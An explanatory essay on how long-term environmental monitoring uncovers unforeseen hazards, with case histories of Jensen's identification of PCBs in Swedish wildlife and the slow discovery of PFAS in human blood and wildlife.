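# Long-term environmental monitoring and the discovery of hazards no one predicted

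## Why some hazards cannot be found by looking for them

Long-term environmental monitoring is the repeated measurement of air, water, soil, living things or human tissue over years or decades, using methods consistent enough that early and late results can be compared. Public agencies do much of it, for purposes such as weather forecasting, managing fisheries and enforcing pollution limits, but universities, museums and amateur naturalists also keep records. Monitoring revealed several of the worst environmental harms of the twentieth century, often to people who were measuring something else. Scientists found PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), a family of industrial chemicals, in wildlife while looking for pesticides, and they found the Antarctic ozone hole through routine readings that had begun long before anyone suspected a threat to the ozone layer.

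Manufacturers and regulators had usually looked for harm before a product went into wide use. They used formal or informal risk assessment, but its structure excludes certain harms no matter how carefully the assessor works.

### What a risk assessment leaves out

The assessor first names a hazard, a kind of damage that the substance might do, such as liver damage. The assessor then estimates exposure, meaning how much of the substance people or animals will take in and by what route. The third step is to estimate effect, the relation between dose and damage, for which assessors of chemicals rely heavily on animal tests. Suppose that rats show no liver damage at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The assessor divides that dose by a safety factor, commonly 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, and gets a daily limit of 0.1 milligrams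 per kilogram. If people take in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day from food, their exposure is a hundredth of the limit, and the substance passes the assessment.

A risk assessment whose figures all concern the liver leaves out harm to other organs. The International Risk Governance Council describes risk as a combination of a consequence's likelihood and its severity, and nobody can estimate either one for a consequence that nobody has thought of. Nobody tests animals for such a harm, and it adds nothing to the estimated risk, so in practice it counts as impossible.

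Assessments also go wrong in more ordinary ways. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a 2001 chapter that draws conclusions from case histories of hazards, gives two examples. American regulators underestimated how much MTBE, a petrol additive, leaked from storage tanks at filling stations, so their exposure figures were too low. Assessors of growth hormones for cattle failed to see that young children, whose natural oestrogen levels are low, were the likely group at risk. More data of a foreseeable kind would have corrected both errors, but when no one has thought of the hazard itself, assessors do not know what data to ask for.

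### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Everyday speech uses "uncertainty" for any lack of knowledge. The European Environment Agency separates three conditions, and the separation matters for everything that follows.

Risk, in the strict sense, means that people know all the possible outcomes and can put a sound probability on each. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, gives an example. Nobody knows exactly how much wind, solar or water power an area will supply next year, but if the climate stays as it is, people can use records from past years to estimate how likely different amounts are.

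Under uncertainty, people can name a possible outcome but have no adequate basis for giving it a probability. British veterinary officials were in this position with BSE, or mad cow disease, a new cattle disease that appeared in 1986. They recognized that it might pass to humans and judged the possibility acceptably slight, but no one had the evidence to estimate its probability.

Ignorance means not knowing that a particular harm is possible. Doctors gave the synthetic oestrogen DES (diethylstilboestrol) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and years later a rare vaginal cancer appeared in some of the women's daughters. The effect on the next generation was a complete surprise, not a known risk that doctors had underestimated.

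Research can reduce uncertainty fairly directly because researchers know what to study, though it may also reveal new complications. When researchers are ignorant of a hazard, they do not know what to look for. The European Environment Agency observes that governments have often responded to public worry about a new technology with more research on the uncertainties they have already identified, while much of the worry is about what experts have not thought of. Such research may be useful, but it reduces ignorance only by accident.

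Sometimes a whole society is ignorant of a hazard, and sometimes only the decision-makers are. The agency calls the second case "institutional ignorance", and MTBE is an example. Specialists in engines, combustion and air pollution supplied the knowledge behind its introduction, and they largely disregarded its persistence in water and its strong taste and smell, although the information was available. Better communication could have corrected that, but it cannot help when nobody knows about the hazard. Somebody then has to come across the harm in the world, preferably early.

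### What the "Late lessons" reports recommend

The fullest attempt to draw general advice from such histories is a pair of reports from the European Environment Agency, the European Union body that supplies environmental information to policymakers. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) assembled fourteen case histories, including asbestos, benzene, fisheries, BSE and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They asked specialists in each field when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what the consequences were, and what future decision-makers could learn. The editors drew twelve lessons from the answers and made it a rule to use only material from the cases.

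The second collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), followed much the same plan. The editors chose topics with the help of an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health. For each chapter, they approached authors who had already studied the case extensively, gave them seven questions to structure their account, and sent the drafts to outside reviewers.

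The European Environment Agency's first lesson for governments is to "acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as uncertainty and risk". Governments can act on this, though the agency admits it may at first seem impossible, because some properties of a substance are warnings even when nobody knows what harm it might do. An artificial chemical that is new to nature, breaks down slowly and disperses widely will be very hard to remove from the environment if it turns out to be harmful in any way. Regulators who screened for persistence and for accumulation in living bodies would probably face smaller surprises later. A diversity of competing technologies has a similar effect, because no single product is then used everywhere.

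Measures like these limit the size of a surprise but do not reveal it. The second lesson is about how to find it: "Provide adequate long-term environmental and health monitoring and research into early warnings." The histories contain much evidence for this lesson. Reports of harm from asbestos and benzene go back to the nineteenth century, yet for decades no one monitored the effects systematically, and data were collected haphazardly or left uncollated. People presumably assumed that evidence of any serious harm would emerge in time without being sought. British researchers waited until 1989, three years after BSE appeared, to test the assumption that cows did not pass it to their calves. Meanwhile the government kept citing an absence of evidence, although no one was trying to collect any. The research eventually showed that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

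The closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* recommends long-term monitoring of "surprise sensitive" parameters, such as bees, amphibians, invertebrates and foetuses. The idea seems to be that certain organisms and stages of life respond to many kinds of disturbance, so an observer can watch them without first deciding which disturbance to expect.

The contributors to the two collections knew the cases first-hand, and some had taken part in them. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, was one of the discoverers of the ozone hole. The editors also chose most of the topics because harm had followed a neglected warning. Such a sample can show how people came upon a hazard and what delayed them, but not how often a monitoring programme runs for thirty years and finds nothing important, which anyone would want to know before paying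 for one. The 2013 report also included a review of 88 alleged false alarms, which confirmed four, but the 88 were cases of regulation that critics thought unnecessary, so the review does not show how often monitoring finds nothing.

In its 2001 lessons, the European Environment Agency calls the discovery of the ozone hole essentially serendipitous, which it says is hardly reassuring about deliberate monitoring. It also warns that monitoring and research may add to the confusion. For example, when Canadian modellers put more and more biological data into a mathematical model of interacting fish species, the interactions became less predictable.

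### Surveillance, targeted monitoring and by-products

Some kinds of monitoring are more likely than others to find the unexpected. Targeted monitoring measures chosen variables to answer a stated question or choose between stated hypotheses, as when a water company tests a river every week to see whether nitrate stays below a legal limit. Surveillance monitoring measures many things, over a wide area or a long time, without a hypothesis fixed in advance. For example, a national survey might record the temperature, oxygen, dissolved salts and insect life of hundreds of rivers every year in case someone wants to know. A by-product discovery is an unforeseen finding by a programme set up to answer a different question.

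Broad surveys and targeted programmes lie on a continuum. No survey measures everything, and whoever chooses the variables has at least a vague idea of what could matter. Targeted programmes often record more than their question needs, because the instrument picks it up anyway or a careful observer writes it down. By-product discoveries almost always depend on this extra data.

Targeted monitoring is attractive because people can say in advance what the money will buy, but it tends to return to familiar hazards. The European Environment Agency reports a 2011 study by Philippe Grandjean and colleagues, in which the ten most studied substances in environmental health research were all metals, such as copper, lead, zinc and cadmium. About half of the journal articles on the effects of chemicals over the preceding ten years were about established hazards of this kind. Ecologists have long disputed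 whether broad surveillance is a sensible remedy, given its cost.

### Noticing a change, finding its cause, acting on it

A count of forty frogs in a pond shows a decline only when compared with an earlier count, such as four hundred a decade before. The earlier count is a baseline, a record of conditions before a change that lets an observer recognise the change. Specialists on TBT, a tin compound in ship paint, wrote in the 2001 collection that "baseline studies play a vital role in the early detection of adverse trends", and complained that people often underrate them. People underrate them because the baseline for an unforeseen hazard has to be recorded before anyone has a reason to want it.

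Casual impressions are a poor substitute for systematic records. The European Environment Agency describes asbestos workers who pointed to the healthy pensioners at their firm's Christmas party as a sign that the dust was harmless. This was misleading because the pensioners who had died from the dust could not be there. Only a record of everyone who had worked at the firm and what happened to them would have shown whether the dust was harmful.

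Once somebody has noticed a change, the next step is attribution, or establishing what caused it. Researchers must work back from an effect to its possible agents, which is usually harder than assessing the possible effects of a given agent, as in a risk assessment. Around the North American Great Lakes, where bird populations had crashed, intensive research kept raising further questions about the possible causes. If researchers identify the wrong agent, restrictions on it do no good and the harmful one remains in use.

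To judge whether an association is causal, scientists still use a list that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. Its nine items include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, whether the suspected cause came before the effect, and whether a larger dose goes with a larger effect. David Gee, who started the "Late lessons" project, argues in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) that the list works better for accepting a cause than for rejecting one. Where many causes act together, studies in different places will often disagree even if the suspected agent is harmful.

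A 2002 review argued that chlorine-based chemicals could not explain the decline in sperm counts, because in some countries the decline had begun before those chemicals spread. Gee replies that when several causes are at work, one may start a decline and another may contribute later. This reasoning is sound, but it makes a suspected cause harder to rule out.

The third step is action, and the time it takes varies. According to Gee's chapter for the European Environment Agency, four to seven human cases were enough to bring prompt regulation in each of the cases of DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. These people had very rare cancers or, with DBCP, damaged sperm production. The cancers' rarity presumably helped, because a few cases stand out when the normal number is close to zero, whereas the same number of extra heart attacks would have gone unnoticed. With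 sulphur pollution, by contrast, Norway accepted in 1976 that the damage was serious and that sulphur emissions were to blame, but the United Kingdom acknowledged the causal link only in 1985.

Monitoring can help a great deal with noticing, and a long record often helps with attribution too, but monitoring has less influence on the last step. In the preface to the 2001 report by Harremoës and colleagues, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's executive director, remarks that a lack of political will seems to matter even more in these histories than the availability of trusted information.

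### How an instrument registers a compound that nobody can name

Many of the finds came from chemical laboratories and depended on how the instruments work. To find out what is in a sample of fish fat or river water, a chemist first has to separate the mixture. In gas chromatography, a gas carries the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube with a coating on its inner wall. Compounds that cling to the coating travel more slowly, so different compounds reach the detector at the far end at different times. The chromatogram plots the detector's signal against time. Ideally, each compound appears as a separate peak. The peak's position shows how long the compound took, and the area under it indicates how much of the compound there was.

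This trace does not identify the compounds that produced its peaks. The detector responds to a general physical property. One common type reacts to any molecule that readily captures electrons, as many molecules containing chlorine do, so it reacts in the same way to a famous pesticide and to a substance that no chemist has ever described. To identify a peak, the chemist must already suspect a particular compound, inject a pure sample of it, and check whether it comes through at the same time.

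A mass spectrometer at the end of the tube provides more information. It knocks electrons off the molecules, which makes many of them break, and then sorts the charged pieces by mass. The result is a mass spectrum, a pattern of lines in which each line represents one mass and its height reflects how many pieces of that mass arrived. Certain elements produce recognisable patterns. Chlorine atoms, for example, come in two natural weights, 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. A molecule with one chlorine atom therefore produces a pair of lines two units apart, the lighter about three times as tall as the heavier, and a molecule with two chlorine atoms produces three lines in a ratio of roughly 9 to 6 to 1. A chemist can often use these patterns to count the chlorine atoms in a compound without knowing what the compound is.

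Fully identifying a compound takes longer. Software compares its spectrum with a library of spectra from known compounds, and a substance missing from the library produces no match or a misleading one. The chemist must then infer a likely structure from the fragments and confirm it with a pure reference sample, because molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement can have almost identical spectra. Few laboratories have a reason to do this work for a peak that no one asked about. A laboratory asked to measure ten pesticides can report those ten results and omit any other peak.

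## Chemical surveys that turned up something else: PCBs and PFAS

PCBs went into industrial use in 1929, but no one reported them in a wild animal for more than thirty years. They are oily or resinous substances that tolerate heat and hardly conduct electricity. New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) listed their uses in Sweden as electrical insulation, hydraulic and lubricating oils, paints, lacquers, varnishes and plastics, and noted that they did not seem to be used as an insecticide. Chemists who tested wildlife in those years were mostly looking for insecticides, which farmers deliberately spread over the countryside, and did not expect to find transformer fluid in fish.

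### Unknown peaks in Swedish pike

In October 1964 Sören Jensen, a chemist at the University of Stockholm, began a survey of residues of DDT, a chlorinated insecticide that farmers had used heavily since the end of the Second World War. His gas chromatograph showed the expected peaks for DDT and its breakdown products, but in pike it also showed up to fourteen peaks that he could not identify. Jensen described the work in "The PCB Story" (*Ambio*, 1972).

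Jensen compared pike from the south of Sweden through to the north to test whether the fish were making the compounds themselves. If they were, the amounts should have been much the same wherever pike live. He concluded from the comparison that the source was not natural.

Mercury was a more topical possibility, because Swedish farmers treated seed with mercury compounds against fungus, and the treated seed had poisoned birds. Jensen ruled mercury out using pheasants, which eat grain from the fields and so should have had obvious residues of the seed treatment in them.

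The insecticides were harder to exclude. Sunlight or an animal's body can alter DDT, so the unknown peaks might have been forms of it that no one had yet described. To test this, Jensen needed animals that had died before the insecticides existed, so he analysed eagle feathers from the Swedish Museum of Natural History, which had specimens going back to 1880. New Scientist dated the earliest feather containing the compounds to 1944, while Jensen's 1972 article gives 1942. Both dates fall before DDT came into general agricultural use, though 1944 leaves little margin. Old feathers can also pick up contamination from museum air and dust, but that would presumably have affected the nineteenth-century feathers too, and Jensen did not find the compounds in them.

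He then treated the compounds with strong alkali and concentrated acid. The alkali removes hydrogen and chlorine from DDT, converting it to a related compound, DDE, so the DDT peak disappears and the DDE peak grows. The acid destroys certain other chlorinated insecticides, such as dieldrin. The unknown compounds survived both treatments, suggesting that their chlorine atoms were attached to carbon rings, which hold chlorine tightly. Their survival also meant that they would probably last a long time in a lake.

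### Working out the formula from one eagle

Jensen could not identify the compounds until he had material from an eagle found dead in the Stockholm archipelago. Eagles there accumulate persistent compounds from all the fish they eat, so an eagle can supply far more material than a pike.

The mass spectrometer showed groups of lines beginning at masses 324, 358, 392 and 426, each 34 higher than the one before. Neither DDT, whose lightest molecules have a mass of 352, nor DDE, at 316, fits this series. The lighter, more common kind of chlorine atom has a mass of 35 and a hydrogen atom a mass of 1, so replacing one hydrogen with one chlorine adds 34. The eagle therefore seemed to contain versions of the same basic molecule with different numbers of chlorine atoms.

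Chemists could work out the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule by comparing the heights of the lines within each group with predicted ratios. About three in four chlorine atoms are of the light kind. If a molecule has five chlorine atoms, the chance that all are light is (3/4)⁵, or about 24 per cent, and the chance that exactly one is heavy is 5 × (1/4) × (3/4)⁴, or about 40 per cent. The line at 326 should therefore be taller than the line at 324, and the heights at 324, 326, 328 and 330 should be roughly in the ratio 6:10:7:2. With six chlorine atoms, the ratio is about 5:10:8:4.

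Once the number of chlorine atoms is known, the rest is subtraction:

| Lightest mass in the group | Chlorine atoms | Mass with hydrogen in place of chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| 324 | 5 | 324 − (5 × 34) = 154 |
| 358 | 6 | 358 − (6 × 34) = 154 |
| 392 | 7 | 392 − (7 × 34) = 154 |
| 426 | 8 | 426 − (8 × 34) = 154 |

Biphenyl consists of two rings of six carbon atoms joined by a single bond, with ten hydrogen atoms attached to the rings. Its molecular mass is therefore 12 × 12 + 10 = 154. Its chlorinated forms are the polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs.

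The arithmetic does not quite prove the identification, because acenaphthene, a compound in coal tar, has the same twelve carbon and ten hydrogen atoms as biphenyl and therefore the same mass. But industry was making chlorinated biphenyls in large quantities, and a commercial PCB mixture gives a similar series of peaks on a chromatogram. Chlorine can replace hydrogen at any of biphenyl's ten positions, so 209 different compounds are possible. A commercial product contains many of them, which explains why Jensen had seen so many peaks.

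### DDT figures that were partly PCB

Looking back in 1972, Jensen realised that earlier DDT measurements had partly measured PCBs. Some PCBs travel through a chromatograph at nearly the same speed as DDT and its breakdown products, and the equipment of the 1960s could not separate them well. The detector responded to both, and chemists converted the whole area of any peak that appeared at the right time for DDT into an amount of DDT.

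Suppose a fish contained 8 units of DDT and enough PCB to add 2 units to the same peak. The chemist would have reported 10 units of DDT. If ten years later the fish in that lake contained 5 units of DDT and enough PCB to add another 5, the chemist would again have reported 10, and a reader of the two reports would have concluded that DDT was not declining. The same error could lead a biologist who compared reported DDT levels with the health of birds to blame DDT for damage that PCBs had at least partly caused.

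Laboratories could get around the problem by treating samples with alkali, which converts DDT to DDE but leaves PCBs unchanged. Whatever remains at the DDT position after treatment is not DDT. Laboratories could therefore correct old results, including published figures, only if they still had the samples.

Jensen also thought that a systematic search of sewage sludge might have found PCBs sooner. This seems plausible, because sludge collects what factories and homes wash down their drains, and persistent fat-soluble chemicals tend to stick to it. A chemist working on sludge would also have had no reason to restrict the search to insecticides. But sludge contains a great many compounds, and someone would still have had to spend months investigating peaks that nobody had asked about.

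### From discovery to a ban

By December 1966, when New Scientist reported the discovery, Jensen had found PCBs in about 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in other fish and fish spawn, and in the dead eagle. He had also found them in his own hair, his wife's, and their five-month-old daughter's, and concluded that the baby had taken them in with her mother's milk. PCBs had also turned up in the air over London and Hamburg and in seals off Scotland, and the magazine presumed that they were present throughout the world.

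Jensen identified PCBs thirty-seven years after they first went into industrial use. He did so only about two years after starting his survey, so nearly all the delay came before anyone had noticed that there was something to explain. Other chemists followed quickly and had published about 120 papers on PCBs by 1972. According to Stockholm University's *In Memoriam* (2023), an obituary of Jensen, Sweden banned the use of PCBs that year, six years after the discovery, and other countries followed. The European Union did not order the elimination of remaining PCBs until 1996, and it set a deadline of 2010.

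Evidence that PCBs could poison people had existed since the 1930s, though it was weak and few policymakers saw it. Jensen's new finding was that PCBs had escaped from their industrial uses and were accumulating in animals and people.

### Why the same methods missed PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals with carbon chains on which fluorine has replaced the hydrogen. American manufacturers started using them widely in the 1940s. The two most important in the history of their discovery are PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) and PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), which each have eight carbon atoms. The bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong that sunlight, bacteria and animal digestion do not easily break these compounds down, which makes them at least as persistent as PCBs. Even so, the chemists who were finding PCBs everywhere in the late 1960s did not soon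 find PFAS.

Surveys for DDT and PCBs did not detect PFAS because their methods removed PFAS at almost every step. To look for DDT or PCBs, a chemist mixes the tissue with a solvent that dissolves fat, keeps the solvent and discards the rest. PFAS, however, have a fluorinated chain that the review *Legacy and Emerging Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* describes as repelling both water and fat, which is why manufacturers used them to protect carpets and food packaging. Most PFAS also have a water-attracting group at one end, such as an acid. In blood, they bind to the protein albumin, which the chemist discards along with the PFAS.

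Gas chromatography was also poorly suited to detecting any PFOS or PFOA that did get into the solvent. It works only on compounds that vaporise without breaking down, and the charged forms of these acids do not vaporise readily. A chemist can first convert PFOA into a more volatile compound, but would do so only if looking for an acid of this kind. The mass spectrum would have been less helpful than it was for PCBs, because natural fluorine atoms all have the same mass, 19, and so do not produce the groups of lines from which Jensen could count chlorine atoms.

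Chemists surveying pesticides could therefore analyse thousands of animals contaminated with PFAS and get chromatograms that showed only pesticide peaks. The lack of unexplained peaks was no evidence that the animals were free of PFAS.

### Too much fluorine in human blood

The first sign came from research on fluoride, the simple form of fluorine that many towns add to drinking water to protect teeth. In 1968, Donald Taves, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, published evidence in *Nature* that his own blood serum contained two forms of fluorine. One form mixed freely with radioactive fluoride that he added to the sample, as ordinary fluoride should. The other did not, and he could detect it only after burning the sample to ash.

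The discovery was immediately useful in a dispute about drinking water. Physiologists had measured fluoride in the blood of people from towns whose water contained between 0.15 and 2.5 parts per million, and found no difference between the averages. They inferred that the body keeps its fluoride level constant. But their standard method included ashing, so it counted both forms together, and Taves showed that ordinary fluoride made up only about a tenth of the total. The other form could have masked any difference between the towns. Researchers had been counting a contaminant as fluoride, much as wildlife analysts had been counting PCBs as DDT.

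Guy, Taves and Brey (1975), in *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma*, tested 106 plasma samples from blood banks in five cities whose water contained between 0.1 and 5.6 parts per million of fluoride. They measured the fluoride in one untreated portion of each sample and in another portion burned at 600 °C, and took the difference as the fluorine bound in organic compounds. Inorganic fluoride in the plasma rose with fluoride in the water. Organic fluorine averaged 1.35 micromoles per litre and was unrelated to the water supply, so it had to come from another source. Earlier tests on eleven animal species, including cows, pigs and chickens, had found no organic fluorine above the detection limit.

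To identify the organic compounds, Warren Guy and his colleagues began with twenty litres of pooled human plasma. They removed the ordinary fluoride by dialysis, freeze-dried what was left, extracted it with methanol, and passed it through two columns that separate compounds by how strongly they cling to the packing. One main peak emerged. To check that it did not come from their equipment, they ran cow plasma through the same process and found no such peak. They also analysed blood before and after storing it in blood-bank plastic bags, and found that the organic fluorine had not come from the bags.

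Guy and colleagues analysed the purified material by nuclear magnetic resonance, which places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies its atoms absorb. The frequency a fluorine atom absorbs depends on the atoms around it, so the spectrum helps show the molecule's structure. The unknown spectrum closely resembled that of PFOA. Most of its signals differed from PFOA's by a constant 2 parts per million, which could be an effect of the calibration, but the signal from the fluorine atoms on the carbon next to the end group differed by about 6 parts per million. This suggested a similar chain with a different end group. They thought an amide or an ester likely and mentioned a sulfonic acid derivative as another possibility; PFOS has a sulfonic acid at its end.

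The researchers concluded that human tissues were widely contaminated with traces of organic fluorine compounds from commercial products. They were essentially right, a quarter of a century before surveys made PFAS a public concern. But few laboratories could follow up the finding, because the method needed litres of blood to characterise one compound and ashing captured the fluorine unevenly. When the researchers ashed a sample of pure PFOA, they recovered only 21 per cent of its fluorine, so the true amounts in blood may have been several times higher than their figures.

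### What the manufacturers knew

Guy's group needed pure reference samples of the likely candidates to identify the compound with confidence. 3M, a Minnesota company, was best placed to help. It made fluorochemicals and sold them in Scotchgard, a stain-repellent spray. Guy telephoned the company on 20 August 1975. 3M's *Telephone Conversation* (1975), an employee's memo of the call, shows that Guy named Scotchgard-treated fabrics and Teflon cookware as possible sources and asked whether 3M's fluorinated acids were in Scotchgard or other consumer goods. The employee wrote "We plead ignorance", and told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer and not an acid of that type.

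The memo also contains a serious objection. A study from 1959 or 1960 had apparently found similar amounts of fluorine in human plasma, before the use of Scotchgard and Teflon cookware grew. If that fluorine was organic, those products could not explain it. The employee noted, however, that it might not have come from fluorochemicals. Analysis of old blood could have helped settle the question, as old feathers had for Jensen.

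3M followed up on the call. LaZerte (1975), in *Telephone Call from Dr. Warren S. Guy*, reported a further conversation on 22 August to colleagues including 3M's general counsel and its toxicology and medical staff. According to an internal 3M chronology, *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood*, the company's analytical laboratory compared Guy's spectrum with those of PFOA and an eight-carbon sulphur compound between 17 and 21 September. On 22 September, Taves called to ask whether 3M would analyse the sample further. In October, Guy sent a 3M scientist a copy of the paper and asked for ideas on characterising the compounds better.

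Swanson (2019), who had sued 3M as attorney general of Minnesota, told a US House committee that the company had misled the two scientists about Scotchgard. The August memo fits that account but does not prove it. It was presumably true that Scotchgard's main ingredient was a polymer, and the memo does not show whether the employee knew the product contained fluorinated acids. The chronology is better evidence about the company as a whole, because it shows that 3M had the reference spectra and knew what the question was.

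Swanson said that 3M's own animal studies had found the chemicals toxic in the 1950s, that the company knew by the 1960s that they did not degrade in the environment, and that in 1970 a customer had abandoned a test of its firefighting foam because the foam killed all the fish. She had opposed 3M in court, but she cited the company's own documents. The Environmental Working Group, an American campaign organisation, has collected similar papers. Its *For decades, polluters knew PFAS chemicals were dangerous* lists a 1965 DuPont study in which rats developed heavier livers and kidneys, a 1966 3M study that found acute toxicity in rats, 3M's 1977 tests of workers' blood, and a finding the same year that PFOS was "more toxic than anticipated". In FOX 9's *3M video depositions shed light on PFAS litigation, company's research*, lawyers questioned 3M researchers about an experiment, which FOX 9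 dated to 1979, in which all the monkeys died. One scientist testified that the results could be of concern for humans, depending on the dose.

These documents show that the companies had evidence of toxicity and persistence, and by 1975 of widespread human exposure, but not that anyone then knew how such small amounts would affect the general population. Still, regulators and independent scientists knew little about the hazards partly because they lacked much of the information the companies held.

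Knowledge did not always circulate inside 3M either. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist* (2024) reports that in 1997 the company assigned Kris Hansen, a chemist who had worked there for about a year, to test human blood for fluorochemicals. She found them in the blood of the general population. She believed the company was learning of this for the first time, according to FOX 9's *Former 3M scientist who made ‘unsettling’ PFAS discovery says bosses deceived her*, but Guy had called 3M more than twenty years earlier.

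### The wildlife survey of 2001

Hansen, who worked in 3M's environmental laboratory, was the lead author of the 2001 paper that described a practical way to measure PFAS in blood and tissue. The method separates the compounds in a flowing liquid instead of a gas, so they do not have to vaporise. The instrument then sprays the liquid through an electrically charged needle. PFOS readily forms a negative ion, so it enters the mass spectrometer charged and intact.

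The PFOS ion has a mass of 499, made up of eight carbon atoms (96), seventeen fluorine atoms (323) and the sulfonate end (80). The instrument can let through only ions of mass 499, break them by collision with a gas, and count only the fragments of mass 80. Very few other compounds pass both filters, so the chemist can measure a few billionths of a gram in a gram of liver. But an instrument set up this way detects only the compounds the chemist has chosen, so it would not have shown the fourteen peaks that Jensen saw.

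John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan of Michigan State University used the method to look for PFAS in wildlife. Their article *Global distribution of perfluorooctane sulfonate in wildlife* (2001) was the first report of PFOS in animals on a global scale. Giesy, Kannan and Jones (2001), in *Global Biomonitoring of Perfluorinated Organics*, summarised the whole programme, which had analysed about 1,700 samples since April 1999. The samples came from archived tissues of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, and the team tested them for PFOS, PFOA and two related compounds. PFOS was by far the most common:

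| Animals | Samples | Share with detectable PFOS | Highest concentration (ng/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine mammals | 400 | 77% | 1,520 (liver) |
| Mink | 200 | 100% | 4,900 (liver) |
| Birds | 460 | 60% | 2,220 (plasma) |
| Fish and shellfish | 470 | 38% | 920 (muscle) |
| Land mammals | 50 | 50% | 200 (liver) |
| Frogs and turtles | 40 | 14% | 700 (liver) |

PFOS had evidently spread far beyond the places where people made and used it, though levels were much higher in industrial regions. The livers of Alaskan polar bears contained 180 to 680 nanograms of PFOS per gram (parts per billion). Albatrosses on Midway Atoll, in the middle of the North Pacific, had 3 to 26 nanograms per millilitre of plasma or serum, and cormorants and gulls from the Great Lakes had about ten times as much. The blood of ringed and grey seals contained 3 to 50 nanograms per millilitre in the Canadian and Norwegian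 Arctic and 14 to 230 in more contaminated places such as the Baltic.

The survey also showed that PFOS builds up along a food chain. Carp from Saginaw Bay in Michigan contained an average of 120 ng/g, and mink that ate such carp had about 22 times that concentration in their livers.

The survey's negative results are less informative. Giesy and colleagues found no measurable PFOS in Weddell seals from the Antarctic, but they could not measure concentrations below 35 ng/g in those samples. Most of the range they reported for Arctic seals is below that limit, so the Antarctic seals might have carried as much PFOS as some Arctic ones. The comparison is rough because concentrations differ between tissues.

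The wildlife survey was targeted monitoring that eventually followed Taves's unexpected finding of more than thirty years before. Unlike Jensen, the team knew which compounds to look for, four in all, and 3M had supplied much of the groundwork. *Perfluorooctanesulfonate and Related Fluorochemicals in Fish-Eating Water Birds* (Giesy and Kannan, 2001), a longer report, is marked "Prepared for: 3M".

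Researchers were meanwhile using the method on people. Giesy and colleagues cite serum concentrations of up to 12.8 micrograms of PFOS and 114 micrograms of PFOA per millilitre in workers at fluorochemical plants. That PFOS figure is more than five times the highest in the table for birds. In *Historical Comparison of Perfluorooctanesulfonate, Perfluorooctanoate, and Other Fluorochemicals in Human Blood*, Olsen, Huang and colleagues (2005), who included 3M staff, analysed samples from volunteers in a community health study, 178 from 1974 and 178 from 1989. They found higher typical concentrations of PFOS and PFOA in the later group. The comparison is imperfect because the 1974 samples were serum and the 1989 samples plasma, but it confirmed that the compounds had been in people's blood when Guy telephoned.

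### Restrictions on PFAS

In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related products. 3M's *Project Spring Communication Plan* (2000), a confidential draft from the same month, told spokespeople to describe fluorochemicals as "stable, non-reactive and inert", and gave this as the reason they last a long time. This stability also caused the environmental problem. Public concern grew after the wildlife survey. The review *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* dates the recognition of PFAS as an environmental and health issue to the early 2000s, decades after the internal company studies.

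International restrictions have come one compound or group at a time. The Stockholm Convention, the treaty on persistent pollutants, listed PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019, and both remain listed in 2026. PFOS was listed about sixty years after its widespread use began and forty-one years after Taves's paper.

Rules for drinking water are newer. Since January 2026, European Union law has required member states to meet a limit of either 0.1 micrograms per litre for twenty named PFAS combined or 0.5 micrograms per litre for all PFAS combined. The US Environmental Protection Agency set limits of 4 nanograms per litre each for PFOS and PFOA in 2024, and in 2025 it said it intended to give water suppliers until 2031 to comply. Five European countries proposed restricting nearly all PFAS in 2023, but the European Union has not yet made the proposal law. One argument for treating PFAS as a group is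 that investigating each one separately would take too long, since a 2015 estimate put at least 3,000 on the market.

### A visible signal and a missing one

PCBs produced peaks on chromatograms that chemists were already making, so their discovery depended on someone being curious enough to investigate the peaks. Other laboratories had probably recorded the same peaks and ignored them or counted them as DDT. Laboratories can guard against this fairly cheaply by keeping their chromatograms, noting unexplained peaks, and giving someone time to investigate those that recur.

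Taves noticed PFAS, which pesticide chromatograms would not have revealed, because he measured fluorine in two ways and got different answers. Chemists can make this kind of check without knowing what the missing compounds are, by comparing the total amount of an element with the amount in the compounds they can account for. They still use the idea for PFAS. *Determination of organically bound fluorine sum parameters in river water samples* compares two instruments for measuring all the organically bound fluorine in river water. A large unexplained remainder shows that other fluorine compounds are present, and other methods can then help identify them. For example, Dudášová, Berger and colleagues (2025) used high-resolution screening to identify 78 PFAS in archived fish livers in *Retrospective Identification of Novel and Legacy Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*.

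The check works best for an element that is otherwise scarce in living tissue, as organic fluorine is. It would not reveal a new contaminant made only of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, because the body's own compounds contain the same elements.

### What a concentration says about harm

A chemical survey measures how much of a substance is present. From that, scientists can work out how far it has spread, whether it accumulates, and who is taking it in, but concentrations alone don't show what a given dose does. New Scientist reported in 1966 that PCBs had been found in a baby's hair, but added that nobody knew how much was dangerous. It could only borrow the limit for DDT in air, 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre, in case PCBs were comparable. Giesy and colleagues likewise left the toxic effects of PFOS to investigations that were still under way.

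Comparing contaminated animals with clean ones may not show which chemical caused the harm. An eagle with a high concentration of PCBs has usually eaten many contaminated fish, which also contained DDT and perhaps PFOS. If such eagles fail to breed, a survey that measured only DDT will show a link with DDT. A survey that measured all three may show a link with each, and separating their effects then requires experiments or careful statistical work.

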